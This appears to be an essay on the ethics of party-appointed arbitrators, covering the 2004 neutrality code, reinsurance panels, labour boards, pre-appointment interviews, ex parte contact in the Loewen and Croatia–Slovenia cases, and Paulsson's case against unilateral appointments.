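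The abolitionists' list of abuses is less damning than it appears, because the 1977 code already forbade stalling. An arbitrator who ignored that rule might also ignore a rule against partisanship, and his bias would then be harder to see. A New Jersey judge whom Rau quotes thought the only intellectually honest approach was to admit that party appointees are partisan. Still, a neutrality rule can change how arbitrators behave even if it doesn't change which side they favor. A neutral appointee who wants the port to win may not telephone its lawyers every evening to discuss the case.

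Byrne favoured the compromise the drafters adopted, because a higher standard could do no harm as long as parties could still choose non-neutrals. She also doubted that the benefits depended on partisanship, because an impartial appointee can know a party's industry or legal system just as well.

Another reason to prefer the new default is that parties who expected partisans and end up with two neutrals are at least on equal terms. Halvorsen was at a disadvantage because it expected neutrals and faced one partisan.

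Judge Holtzmann worried that the change could make arbitration less certain. Parties who arbitrated without an institution might keep using partisan arbitrators and never mention neutrality. The loser could then challenge the award over what that silence meant, and the litigation would add uncertainty however the court ruled.

### A code that courts do not enforce

The 2004 code, by its own terms, creates no new grounds for setting an award aside. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts do that for "evident partiality" and a few other reasons, and a breach of the code does not by itself amount to evident partiality. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1983 that the AAA's rules and the code "do not have the force of law". In 2001 another federal appeals court reversed a judge who had set an award aside over a party appointee's alleged breaches of the 1977 code.

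Robert Holtzman calls such codes "wholly aspirational". He also thinks setting an award aside punishes the wrong person, because the winner, who did nothing improper, has to pay for a second arbitration, while the arbitrator cannot be sued.

The code can still determine whether party-appointed arbitrators are neutral when the parties' agreement doesn't say. The *Annotations to the Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes*, which the ABA prepared with the College of Commercial Arbitrators, cite *H&R Block Tax Services v. Wild*, a 2011 case in which two of the three arbitrators were party appointees and all three counted as neutrals because of the code's presumption.

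Institutions can also enforce standards that courts will not. The American Arbitration Association's *Panel Ethics and Guidelines* describes its arbitrators as "bound by" the code. According to Holtzman, if a party challenges an award in court over an arbitrator's failure to disclose a relationship, the association may stop giving that arbitrator new cases and may later remove the arbitrator from its list.

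The code has the least influence on panels that sit without an institution. Their members are often businesspeople chosen for their knowledge of a trade, and Holtzman knew of no mechanism for telling them about the ethics rules. Some courts have also been slow to notice the change. NYU Law's *Second Circuit's Old-Fashioned Approach to Evident Partiality of Party-Appointed Arbitrator* (2019) criticises a federal appeals court for relying on an earlier decision that was based on the 1977 code and the AAA's former rules.

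The 2004 text is still current. The AAA's ethics page lists it alongside 2025 guidance on arbitrators' use of AI tools and mentions no successor, and CPR has the same wording on its website. The AAA amended its commercial rules again in 2022, but the changes described in its *NEW! AAA 2022 Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2022) concern matters such as confidentiality, joining related cases, civility and cybersecurity, not the neutrality of party appointees.

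## Where do openly partisan arbitrators survive, and does the arrangement work?

The 2004 code allowed trades to keep partisan arbitrators, and the American reinsurance trade did. A reinsurer receives part of an insurer's premiums and, in return, covers part of what the insurer pays out on its policies. When the two disagree about what the reinsurer owes, they usually take the dispute to arbitrators who have worked in the business. IRMI's *Vacating a Reinsurance Arbitration Award for Evident Partiality*, a commentary for insurance professionals, describes the traditional panel as a neutral umpire, who presides, and two members who may each be predisposed towards the party that appointed them. Only a small minority of panels are made up entirely of neutral members.

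### Insiders on the panel

Older reinsurance contracts typically require arbitrators to be active or retired officers of insurance companies, or underwriters from the Lloyd's of London market, and to be "disinterested" in the outcome. Schiffer (2021), in *Party-Appointed Arbitrators on the Precipice*, points out that such a clause rules out a stake in the result but does not mention neutrality or impartiality. Another common clause, which appears in a Casualty Actuarial Society presentation (2017), frees arbitrators from strict rules of law and evidence and requires them to apply the customs of the industry, which someone who has never worked in insurance would struggle to do.

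Many of these arbitrators belong to ARIAS·U.S., a non-profit society. According to *About ARIAS•U.S*, it was founded in 1994 and trains and certifies people to sit on insurance and reinsurance panels. It also publishes a code of conduct but, unlike the American Arbitration Association, does not run arbitrations.

Under the ARIAS code, a party-appointed arbitrator may start out predisposed towards the appointing party's position, unless the contract forbids it. He may also talk privately with that party until the panel begins to decide the case. But he should not reach a final judgment until both sides have presented their cases and the panel has deliberated, and he should not let his appointment influence any decision. He must keep the deliberations secret. In a 2011 case, a court disqualified one side's lawyers because their arbitrator had passed them the panel's emails (ARIAS·U.S., 2025).

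An advisory opinion from the society's ethics committee, which began publishing them in 2025, sets another limit. In its hypothetical case, a reinsurer appoints a retired underwriter. Documents then show that more than 20 years earlier he had worked on the contract in dispute, for a different reinsurer, and had written about a similar question. He has forgotten this and feels he can be fair. The committee concluded that he should resign, partly because he would in effect be a witness whom nobody could cross-examine. So a party's arbitrator may favour its position but may not bring his own evidence into the deliberations.

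The code describes an arbitrator who begins as one party's supporter and ends as a judge, but not all arbitrators make that change. Schiffer, a reinsurance lawyer who also arbitrates, writes that some feel obliged to argue their party's case during deliberations and to question the other side's witnesses aggressively. Others think they must vote for their party whatever the evidence. He does not believe most arbitrators behave this way, but he thinks enough do to have stretched the idea of predisposition "to its breaking point".

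### Sphere Drake and the right to waive impartiality

A losing party that accuses the other side's arbitrator of evident partiality will probably fail in court, largely because of federal appeals judge Easterbrook's (2002) opinion in *Sphere Drake Insurance Limited v. All American Life Insurance Company*.

All American had insisted on arbitrating whether six reinsurance policies bound Sphere Drake. It appointed Robert Mangino, Sphere Drake appointed Ronald Jacks, and the two chose Robert Huggins as umpire. Huggins decided for Sphere Drake, Jacks joined him and Mangino dissented. All American then challenged the award in court because Jacks, as a partner in a law firm four years before the arbitration, had billed about 380 hours to Sphere Drake's Bermuda subsidiary on an unrelated matter and had disclosed this only vaguely. A district judge set the award aside. As far as Easterbrook could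 tell, no federal court had done that because of a party-appointed arbitrator since Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925.

The appeals court reversed. Easterbrook reasoned that people can waive almost any statutory protection, including the one against partial arbitrators. An industry may prefer a panel of insiders who understand its customs, even though in a small trade some of them will be friends or rivals of the parties. He called this an "expertise-impartiality tradeoff" and thought the parties were entitled to make it. A party's appointee therefore shows evident partiality only by breaking limits in the parties' agreement. The ARIAS rules did contain limits, since Jacks was expected to judge impartially once the private conversations had stopped, but nobody claimed that his earlier legal work broke them.

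Easterbrook also reasoned more narrowly that a federal judge with the same history could have heard the case, so even full disclosure would not have revealed a risk of partiality. That was enough to decide the appeal without his broader remark that party-appointed arbitrators are mostly "supposed to be advocates", but the remark fits how other courts have come to treat them.

### The Lloyd's decision

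The facts were worse in *Certain Underwriting Members of Lloyds of London v. Florida*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided in 2018. An insurer, Insurance Company of the Americas, claimed under two reinsurance contracts and appointed Alex Campos as its arbitrator. At the panel's first meeting, Campos denied any significant link to the insurer. The panel later awarded the insurer everything it asked for.

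According to an NYU Law commentary by Kei Kajiwara, Campos ran a human resources firm that shared an office suite with the insurer in Mesa, Arizona. In the year of the arbitration, his firm hired one of the insurer's directors as its chief financial officer, and that director testified before the panel. Campos disclosed none of this. A district court set the award aside.

The Second Circuit agreed that these were serious failings under its ordinary test, which asks whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial. But it held that a challenger must prove more when a party appointed the arbitrator, because the reinsurance industry values an arbitrator's professional skill over strict impartiality. The court still required the appointee to have no personal or financial interest in the outcome, and it said a court may vacate an award if the misconduct prejudiced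 it. It then sent the case back to the district court without explaining how much more a challenger must prove.

Kajiwara objects mainly that the court relied on superseded standards. The court cited two decisions from outside reinsurance to support treating party appointees differently. One, about the Sunkist soft drinks business, was decided under the 1977 code and the American Arbitration Association's former rules. The other concerned poultry growers, whose contract did not require neutral appointees and whose industry often used partisan ones. Neither case supports a general rule that party appointees may be less impartial than other arbitrators.

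The Second Circuit could have found better support in the reinsurance industry's own guidance. It quoted an ARIAS guide on the meaning of "disinterested" but left out the guide's comment that party appointees may be predisposed at first unless the contract provides otherwise. The court could have used that comment to argue that these parties had probably expected partisans, although it would still have had to explain why the guide should outweigh the 2004 code. The criticism therefore weakens the court's reasoning more than its result, at least for reinsurance. Kajiwara doubts that the decision will have much effect outside that field, because most major arbitration rules address impartiality expressly.

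Waiver is a harder problem for the decision. The Lloyd's underwriters may have accepted an arbitrator who leaned towards the insurer, but they could hardly have accepted business ties that he had denied. People defend open partisanship partly because both sides know about it, and a rule that makes hidden ties harder to challenge reduces that benefit.

### Union and employer members on labour boards

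Some agreements between unions and employers send disputes to a board with a union member, an employer member and a neutral chair. The union may appoint the business manager of its local branch, and the employer its vice-president for labour relations, so nobody is likely to mistake either appointee for a neutral. Easterbrook used this example in *Sphere Drake* and observed that no one thinks the appointees' predictable loyalty spoils the award.

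The *Code of Professional Responsibility for Arbitrators of Labor-Management Disputes* (1974), which the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service adopted with two arbitration bodies, uses the word "arbitrator" only for an impartial person and excludes "partisan representatives on tripartite boards". It bars an arbitrator from revealing an award to one side before it is issued, but allows for partisan members knowing the terms in advance.

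Side members who see the terms early can catch mistakes. Suppose the chair of a board at a bakery drafts an award that gives Sunday shifts to the longest-serving workers. In private session, the employer's member points out that only two of those workers know how to run the ovens. The union's member answers that the bakery has already agreed to train more. The chair can then add a training period before the award becomes binding, whereas an arbitrator working alone might have learned of the problem only after the award took effect. If the dispute is about wages in a new contract, the side members can also tell the chair which terms their own side could accept.

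Even so, most observers treat the chair as the person who decides, because the two partisan votes cancel out. In 1960 the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the state on its statutes, wrote that only the neutral member of a three-person board is "an arbitrator in the usual sense", and that the others frequently behave more like advocates. It proposed calling the others "party arbitrators" to avoid confusion. But if an award needs a majority, at least one party-appointed member has to sign it, and the chair may be tempted to adjust the terms to get that signature.

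### Party arbitrators in Kaiser's medical cases

California applied the same idea to disputes between patients and Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider whose members agree in advance to arbitrate claims against it. Under Kaiser's rules, a neutral arbitrator can decide alone, or each side can add a party arbitrator. Fields (2020), in *Ethical standards for neutral and party-appointed arbitrators*, explains that these party arbitrators must follow the 2004 code's rules for non-neutrals. California courts expect party arbitrators to be biased and will set aside an award on that ground only if the bias amounts to corruption.

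The rules also give patients a financial reason to do without party arbitrators. If both sides waive them in writing, Kaiser pays the neutral's whole fee. Otherwise the two sides split that fee and each pays its own arbitrator. Suppose the neutral charges $20,000 and each party arbitrator charges $12,000. The patient would pay $22,000 in arbitrators' fees with a three-member panel, and nothing if both sides waived party arbitrators.

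Fields, who represented injured people for 47 years, recommends waiving party arbitrators in small cases but prefers to have one "with whom discussions can be had" in large cases. A partisan on the panel therefore seems useful to a claimant's lawyer, but only when enough money is at stake to justify the fee.

California courts are much stricter about neutral arbitrators than about party arbitrators. In a 1992 Kaiser case, an appeals court held that the neutral arbitrator's failure to disclose that Kaiser had previously hired him as a party arbitrator was grounds for setting aside the award. An arbitrator may openly work for Kaiser's side in one case, but must disclose this before serving as the neutral in another.

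### Is the arrangement worth its costs?

The argument from honesty works best on labour boards. Everyone knows that the union's business manager will support the union, so the chair can take his facts seriously and discount his conclusions. A reinsurance umpire has a harder job because one of the other members may be a committed advocate while the other has an open mind, and she may not know which is which. The same code covers both, and describing them both as "predisposed" does not help her decide how far to discount what each one says.

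This uncertainty can also make the panel unfair. Suppose a case is so close that a fair-minded arbitrator is equally likely to vote for either side. The insurer's appointee always votes for the insurer, while the reinsurer's appointee and the umpire make up their own minds. The reinsurer needs both of their votes, so if those two vote independently of each other, it wins a quarter of the time and the insurer wins the rest. If both appointees were loyal to their own sides, or both were fair-minded, each side would have an even chance. Real arbitrators hear the same evidence and influence one another, so the advantage would usually be smaller, but it would still go to the party whose appointee took the code less seriously. In a 1982 case that Fields cites, a California court accepted partisan appointees on the condition that both sides had equal representation, which the reinsurance system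 can't guarantee.

Expertise is a good reason to want insiders but a weaker reason to want partisans. Easterbrook's point about small trades explains why an industry might tolerate arbitrators who know the parties, but not why those arbitrators should argue for the side that appointed them. Parties also don't always look for expertise. In a discussion that ARIAS·U.S. published in 2025, the arbitrator Susan Mack complained that lawyers appoint people who barely meet a contract's requirement for life insurance experience. Mark Gurevitz, another arbitrator, said that a party whose argument would not seem obvious to people in the business may prefer someone who knows the business less well.

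The best argument for partisan members may be that they reassure the parties. A party cannot attend the deliberations, and it may accept a loss more easily if it knows that someone there understood its case and pressed it. Partisan members provide this reassurance on labour boards and in Fields's large medical cases. They can also help the parties settle. Some reinsurance umpires have asked the two party appointees to mediate together, with the parties' consent, while the umpire stayed out of the talks and remained able to decide the case if the talks failed.

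In return for this reassurance, the parties pay extra fees and fight over the umpire. When the other two votes are predictable, the choice of umpire nearly decides the case. In one case that ARIAS·U.S. describes, the parties could not agree on an umpire, so a federal court had to choose from six candidates, three from each side. In another, the dispute over forming the panel lasted so long that the umpire's disclosures were more than two years old when he was selected. David Raim, who arbitrates life reinsurance cases, said that lawyers struggle to find experienced umpires whose votes they cannot predict.

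The umpire's difficulties continue once the panel is sitting. When ARIAS·U.S. surveyed its members in April 2024, their main ethical concerns included the exclusion of party arbitrators from deliberations, breaches of the limits on private contact, and name-calling. This list does not show how often these things happen, but an umpire who stops talking to one of the partisans deprives that party of what it wanted from its appointment.

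ARIAS·U.S. already offers reinsurers and their customers an alternative, a separate set of rules for panels with three neutral members. Pasich LLP's *Introducing the ARIAS-US Panel Rules* quotes their aim of a panel "free of any bias or predisposition". But speakers at the society's conference in May 2025 said these rules had not been widely adopted and that advocacy and private contact were still the norm. The society's board has set up a task force to study the matter.

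Old contracts explain part of this. According to Mack, the treaties behind a recent wave of life reinsurance disputes mostly date from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s, and such treaties can last as long as the people they insure. But lawyers in these cases often agree to drop an awkward clause, such as one that requires arbitrators to be working executives. They could agree to neutral arbitrators in the same way, but many apparently prefer not to. Once a dispute has begun, both sides must consent to change the panel, and a party that expects its own appointee to be the more effective advocate has little reason to agree.

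## May a party talk privately with the arbitrator it appoints?

A reinsurance arbitrator may discuss a case privately with the party that appointed him until the panel begins to decide it. An arbitrator who is meant to be neutral may not, with two main exceptions. A party's lawyers can interview him before they appoint him, and they can often talk to him again about who should preside. Lawyers call private contact between a decision-maker and one side ex parte communication.

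The 2004 American code and the IBA's 2024 guidelines cover such contact, but two other texts cover it in more detail. One is *Interviews for Prospective Arbitrators* (2015), a guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London. The other is UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024), which the commission adopted in 2023 and which applies to investors' claims against states.

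| | Interview before appointment | Choice of presiding arbitrator | After the tribunal is formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association code, neutral members | Suitability, availability and the general nature of the case, but not the merits | May consult the appointing party | Mainly fees, the arbitrator's status and logistics |
| The same code, non-neutral members | Any aspect of the case, if they later disclose that they talked | May consult the appointing party | Any aspect after notice, except deliberations and issues awaiting decision |
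| IBA guidelines | Availability, qualifications and a basic understanding of the case, but not merits or procedure | Names of candidates, if the talk comes before appointment | No specific exemption |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline | Experience, expertise, availability, general attitudes to procedure and sometimes fees | Criteria and names of candidates | Outside the guideline's scope |
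| UNCITRAL code | Expertise, experience, skills, availability and conflicts of interest | Only if the treaty, the rules or both parties allow it | Only if the treaty, the rules or both parties allow it, and never about issues in the case |

### The interview

Suppose Halvorsen is considering appointing Lindqvist, the professor who has written that a buyer withholding payment must prove the defect. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises her to read the arbitration agreement, check for conflicts of interest and settle a written agenda before she talks to Halvorsen's lawyers. They should meet in her office or another neutral business location, not in a restaurant, and she should accept no fee or hospitality. Thirty minutes is usually enough, and a longer conversation is more likely to stray into the dispute.

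The lawyers may ask whether she can keep two weeks free next spring, how many disputes over heavy machinery she has decided, and whether she has ever worked for Costa Verde. They may not ask her who has to prove what caused the breakdowns, or what she thinks of the port's inspection logs. They also may not avoid this restriction by asking whether "a buyer" who skipped "an inspection" could still blame the seller's welding, because under the guideline, candidates should refuse hypothetical questions that test their position on a likely issue.

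Questions about procedure are harder to classify. Under the guideline, the lawyers could ask whether Lindqvist generally favours extensive document production. But if Halvorsen already plans to demand the port's maintenance records, her answer will help it predict a ruling in this case. In an investment case, the UNCITRAL code would forbid the question if she could reasonably anticipate that the issue would arise.

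A Kluwer Arbitration Blog post on the institute's guidelines says interviewers may test a candidate's understanding of the law that applies to the dispute. But a lawyer who asks Lindqvist to explain the law on proof of defects will probably also find out which side of the argument she takes.

### Why lawyers want interviews and critics distrust them

Arbitrators once abhorred pre-appointment interviews as unseemly but have increasingly accepted them, according to Wolters Kluwer. Lawyers want to meet a candidate before committing their client because arbitration is expensive and the award is hard to overturn. Otherwise they must rely on published information and colleagues' recommendations, which may not show that a candidate is overcommitted or struggles in the language of the hearing.

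In a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, about two-thirds of respondents had been involved in pre-appointment interviews with arbitrators, and only 12% found them inappropriate. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, citing the same survey, reports that experience of these interviews was most common in North America, Latin America and Western Europe, and least common in Africa and the Middle East. *Getting to Know You*, a 2013 post on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, says that a request for an interview "should not raise an eyebrow".

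These figures are old, and they show that people accept interviews, but not that interviewers keep to the permitted subjects. Alston & Bird's *International Arbitration Advisory* (2013) reported growing evidence that more practitioners were questioning candidates about the substance of the case. Practice still varies. Lerners' *Best Practices for Arbitrator Interviews* (2026) describes arbitrator vetting in many Canadian markets as surprisingly informal.

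Critics object even to an interview that stays within the rules. The candidate usually wants the work and spends half an hour trying to impress one side's lawyers, who also give her the first account of the dispute she hears. That may create a bond before the case begins, apart from any psychological effect of being chosen. The lawyers may also learn what she thinks without her saying it, for example by describing the case as one about "a buyer that stopped paying" and watching whether she nods.

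Halvorsen's lawyers would learn little about Lindqvist's view on proof from an interview, because she has published it and both sides can read it. They would gain a bigger advantage from interviewing a candidate who has published nothing, since Costa Verde would not hear what the candidate said or see how they reacted.

One remedy is to interview candidates only jointly with opposing counsel. Rogers cites a 2002 article by Charles Resnick that recommended this, but she notes that parties rarely do it. According to anecdotal reports, they find interviews useful only when they can hold them alone, without the risk of revealing their strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the official purpose of interviews, because a question about free dates reveals no strategy. But some proper questions do reveal it. If Halvorsen's lawyers asked every candidate about metallurgy, Costa Verde would learn which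 issue they expected to decide the case.

A recording would be another safeguard. An earlier edition of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline told arbitrators to tape the interview and give the tape to the other party. The current edition drops this because most jurisdictions no longer follow the practice. It advises candidates to take notes but imposes no general duty to disclose the notes or even that an interview took place. If Halvorsen's lawyers ask an improper question, only they and Lindqvist will know. The lawyers want Lindqvist on the tribunal, and Lindqvist probably wants the appointment, so neither has much reason to report it.

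### Choosing who presides

Private contact often resumes when the two appointees look for a presiding arbitrator. The 2004 American code expressly lets even a neutral appointee consult the appointing party about this choice. Under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline, Dahl could ask Halvorsen what qualities it wants in a presiding arbitrator, or go through a list of names with it. He and Rojas should then exchange their lists.

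Halvorsen's lawyers might tell Dahl that Tan is too busy, or that they would prefer someone with engineering experience. If they said that Tan was likely to accept their argument about proof, they would be discussing the merits of the case, even if the conversation was meant to be about choosing a presiding arbitrator. The distinction is hard to enforce because a party's best reason for wanting a particular presiding arbitrator is often that it expects her to rule in its favour.

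The IBA guidelines exempt talks about possible presiding arbitrators only if they take place before the party's arbitrator is appointed, although the question often comes up afterwards. A separate set of IBA guidelines for lawyers allows them to discuss the choice with an arbitrator their client has already appointed (Ashford 2016, *Guidelines 7–8*). The UNCITRAL code is stricter and requires permission from the treaty, the arbitration rules or both parties.

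Neither side should normally interview Tan alone. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators tells candidates for the presiding role to meet all the parties together, unless one of them has had reasonable notice, stays away and does not object. Rogers sees this difference as evidence that the profession expects something different from party appointees, even though it insists that all arbitrators must be equally impartial. She has a point, since a private meeting that would compromise Tan is not harmless when held with Dahl. The rules seem to tolerate private meetings with Dahl because Costa Verde can meet Rojas privately too.

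### Silence once the tribunal is formed

Private contact about the case should then stop, except to discuss the choice of a presiding arbitrator and a few practical matters. Under the American Arbitration Association code, Rojas could speak to Costa Verde's lawyers about hearing dates, but she would have to tell Halvorsen promptly and hear its views before setting any dates. If she wrote to one side, she would normally have to send the other a copy.

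The UNCITRAL ban covers any contact about the dispute without the other side's presence or knowledge. The other side must know beforehand and have a chance to take part. The ban does not cover a telephone call about an unrelated matter. Under the code, the parties can agree to see a draft award, but they cannot authorize an arbitrator to reveal what the other arbitrators said in deliberations.

Governments and arbitrators broke such rules long before anyone wrote these codes. Rogers recounts that President Theodore Roosevelt sent "personal and confidential" instructions to the American members of the 1903 Alaska boundary tribunal. One of them, Elihu Root, reportedly passed a British arbitrator's private assessment back to Washington. Rogers also quotes a modern arbitrator, Juan Fernández-Armesto, who described a colleague caught emailing details of the deliberations to the party that had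 appointed him.

### Loewen v. United States

The best-known story about a pre-appointment meeting comes from a claim against the United States. ICSID's January 2001 *Decision on hearing of Respondent's objection to competence and jurisdiction* sets out the background. A Mississippi jury had ordered the Loewen Group, a Canadian funeral company, to pay a local competitor $500 million in a dispute over deals worth a few million. To keep its assets from being seized while it appealed, the company had to post a $625 million bond within seven days. It settled for $175 million instead. In 1998 the company and its founder, Raymond Loewen, brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), alleging that the Mississippi courts had treated them unjustly.

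The United States appointed Abner Mikva, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington. At a law school symposium in December 2004, Mikva said he had met Justice Department lawyers before the tribunal was formed, and that one of them told him "if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA". Mikva, who went on to accept the appointment, recalled answering that if the lawyer wanted to put pressure on him, "that does it".

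The United States had already won by the time he told this story. In June 2003 the tribunal called the Mississippi trial "a disgrace" but unanimously dismissed the claims. It held that the company had lost its right to claim when it reorganised as an American business during bankruptcy, and that Raymond Loewen had not shown that he controlled the company.

Rogers describes the remark as deliberate pressure, a threat that the United States would leave NAFTA if it lost. Mikva's account could also mean that the lawyer was only predicting a political backlash. Either way, the lawyer gave Mikva a reason, unrelated to the treaty or the evidence, to favour the government. It is much harder to show that the remark changed the result. The other two arbitrators agreed with Mikva, including Lord Mustill, a retired British judge who had replaced the investors' original appointee.

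Mikva told his audience that arbitrators could meet the parties until the panel was constituted, and he was right about the timing. The problem was what the lawyer said. Rules against discussing the merits do not clearly cover it, because the lawyer offered no argument about who should win. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline comes closer to covering it, since under it candidates should ask interviewers to describe the case in general terms and avoid advocacy.

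A clearer rule would still have depended on someone reporting the conversation. Raymond Loewen asked a federal court to set the award aside, but his petition listed grounds such as a failure to hear evidence and did not mention partiality, and the court dismissed it as too late. Opinio Juris' *Federal Court Refuses to Vacate NAFTA Award in Loewen* (2005) criticised this ruling because Loewen had filed within three months of the tribunal's last decision, in September 2004, which clarified that he had lost on all his claims. If the three months ran from the main award, as the ruling implies, the deadline had passed more than a year before Mikva spoke in public, so a petition based on his story would also have failed.

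### Croatia and Slovenia

The other case involved contact during the deliberations. Croatia and Slovenia had disputed their land and sea border since the break-up of Yugoslavia, and in 2009 they agreed to arbitrate before a tribunal of five. Each state appointed one of its own nationals, according to a lecture by Singapore's Chief Justice (Singapore Judiciary, 2016). Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, who had previously run UNCITRAL's secretariat and almost certainly knew the rules.

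In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of telephone calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, a foreign ministry official who represented Slovenia in the case. He told her how the tribunal was likely to rule, and they discussed how he might persuade the other arbitrators, including by presenting material from Slovenia's side as his own notes. Both resigned within a day or so. Croatia's parliament voted to abandon the arbitration, and Croatia's appointee also resigned. Slovenia named the president of the International Court of Justice to replace Sekolec, but the replacement stepped down within days. The tribunal's president then filled both seats with arbitrators from Norway and Switzerland.

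Croatia argued that Slovenia's conduct entitled it to end the arbitration. In June 2016 the reconstituted tribunal agreed that Slovenia had broken the arbitration agreement, but it decided that the case could continue because new members could consider the evidence afresh. It also found that the notes Sekolec had circulated contained no facts or arguments that were not already on the record. A year later it issued a final award that gave Slovenia most of the disputed Bay of Piran. Croatia refused to accept the award, and in 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Slovenia's complaint about the refusal.

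Replacing Sekolec was easier than deciding whether his conduct had compromised the tribunal's work. The tribunal had to decide that itself, and three of its five members had deliberated with him. Their conclusion may well have been correct, but Croatia had little reason to trust it. Slovenia's main penalty was that Croatia would not carry out the award, which no rule on private contact had prescribed.

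The rules did not reveal the contact in either case. Mikva volunteered his story, and someone intercepted Sekolec's calls. The UNCITRAL code, written after both episodes, requires arbitrators who cannot comply to resign and leaves challenges and sanctions to the treaty or the arbitration rules, but it gives the other side no way to find out about a private call.

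## Should parties lose the power to appoint an arbitrator?

Rules on private contact assume that each side will appoint an arbitrator. Jan Paulsson, who has acted as counsel or arbitrator in hundreds of international cases, thinks the problem starts with the appointment itself. In a lecture at the University of Miami in April 2010, he proposed to "forbid, or at least rigorously police" unilateral appointments. Michael Schneider, then president of the Swiss Arbitration Association, wrote in a reply, *Forbidding unilateral appointments of arbitrators* (ASA Bulletin, 2011), that Paulsson saw himself in "a minority of one" but hoped to be in the majority well before 2060.

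### Paulsson's argument

Paulsson had set out much of the argument a year earlier in a blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* It goes roughly like this:

1. Arbitrators have legitimate authority because both parties have confidence in them.
2. A party has little reason for confidence in someone its opponent chose alone.
3. A party that chooses alone will look for whoever is most likely to help it win.
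4. Anything useful that a party appointee does, a jointly or neutrally chosen arbitrator could do as well.
5. The parties should therefore choose every arbitrator together or leave the choice to a neutral body.

The fourth premise is a reply to the usual reasons for party appointment. Three arbitrators are less likely than one to blunder, and some disputes need special knowledge, but neither point requires the two sides to choose separately. Separate choices can even produce a worse mix of skills. Halvorsen and Costa Verde might each appoint an expert in sales contracts, leaving nobody who understands welding, whereas a single body filling all three seats could include an engineer.

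The second premise matters most when a tribunal is divided. If Dahl and Tan rule against Costa Verde and Rojas dissents, Costa Verde will probably conclude that Rojas understood the case and that Dahl misled Tan. Paulsson thinks Costa Verde would more easily accept a loss before a single arbitrator if both companies had an equal say in choosing that person.

He accepts that most tribunals are unanimous, but in an article for the American Bar Association's *International Arbitration Committee Newsletter Regarding Arbitrator Appointments* (2013) he argues that arbitrators can reach unanimity by compromising on the result. If Costa Verde owes the full $12 million and Tan agrees to $10 million so that Rojas will sign, Halvorsen loses $2 million and the award's written reasons no longer explain the result. Paulsson also knows of arbitrators who offered to trade votes from one case to the next.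 Perhaps more often, an arbitrator who has no preference about who wins will still go along with the lawyer who appointed him when that lawyer wants a later hearing date.

Paulsson called party appointment a "moral hazard", a term from insurance. Money and Banking's *Moral Hazard*, a primer, explains that the term once referred to insurers' need to judge their customers' integrity, and that economists later used it to describe incentives. The owner of an insured building, for example, has less reason to install sprinklers. Paulsson uses the term more loosely, for an arrangement that tempts people to behave badly.

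Part of his complaint fits what economists mean by moral hazard. If Rojas favours Costa Verde in the hope of another appointment, Halvorsen is harmed and cannot see it happening, because the tribunal deliberates in private. But Lindqvist, the professor who thinks buyers must prove defects, would vote the same way with no hope of future work, so an economist would not call her vote moral hazard. Better incentives might fix the problem with Rojas, but they would not stop Halvorsen from choosing Lindqvist for her opinions.

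### The Alaska boundary

One of Paulsson's examples is the 1903 dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. As Rogers retells it, the United States had bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 without a proper title search. Some documents suggested that Britain had promised Russia a ten-mile strip of coast in 1825, but others cast doubt on this. Few people cared until lumber, fish and gold made the coast valuable. Canada, whose foreign affairs Britain still controlled, wanted an outlet to the sea from the Yukon gold fields.

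The tribunal had three members from each side and no neutral. The United States appointed Henry Cabot Lodge, an expansionist reputed to hate the British; George Turner, a former senator who had publicly endorsed the American position; and Elihu Root, who was Secretary of War at the time. President Roosevelt sent the three secret instructions as part of a long series of letters about the need to win. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, later complained that the Americans were "neither judicial by position nor by character".

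The United States won most of what it wanted by four votes to two, because Lord Alverstone, the English judge among Britain's appointees, voted with the three Americans. The two Canadian members refused to sign.

The case shows what a government may do when nothing limits its choice. It is weaker evidence against modern tribunals, which have a presiding arbitrator whom neither side controls. A rule barring governments from appointing their own cabinet members would also have excluded Root without abolishing party appointment. And the arbitrator who cast the deciding vote voted against the side that had appointed him, contrary to what Paulsson's third premise suggests.

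### From a ban to a default rule

By 2013 Paulsson was dismissing as a straw man the claim that he wanted to stop parties from choosing their arbitrators. In the American Bar Association article, he proposed only a default rule, under which a neutral authority would appoint all three arbitrators unless the parties had agreed on the whole tribunal or expressly provided for unilateral appointments. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) already worked this way. His book of the same year, *The Idea of Arbitration*, likewise urges parties to reconsider unilateral appointments and, according to Rogers, suggests procedures to encourage them to do so.

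A critic argued in Wolters Kluwer's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments* (2017) that there is no real difference between parties who expressly agree to appoint one arbitrator each and parties who adopt rules that provide for it, because both have consented. That is a fair point if lawyers advised both parties properly, but a company can adopt a whole set of rules in one sentence without thinking about who the arbitrators will be.

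Paulsson (2017) proposed a stricter version in *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?* He said that parties could appoint their best friends if they liked, as long as everything was in the open, but that they should not be able to depart from the default until a dispute had arisen. Under this rule, Halvorsen and Costa Verde could not agree in their original contract to appoint their own arbitrators. Once the cranes broke down, either company could insist on neutral appointments by refusing to agree to anything else.

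Hans Smit, a law professor at Columbia, would have banned party appointees unless the parties disclosed and accepted that these arbitrators were advocates. Smit (2010) said in *The pernicious institution of the party-appointed arbitrator* that objectivity requires arbitrators to be as ready to rule against their appointing party as they would be if sitting alone, and that in his experience most were not. Even those willing to rule against their party might bargain for lower damages or a more lenient order on legal fees in return for joining a unanimous award.

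Smit's exception for open advocates resembles the old American system. He described it as if it were still the norm, although the 2004 code had reversed that system's presumption six years earlier. He wanted no party appointees at all in investment disputes, because those awards bind a state's population as well as the two parties.

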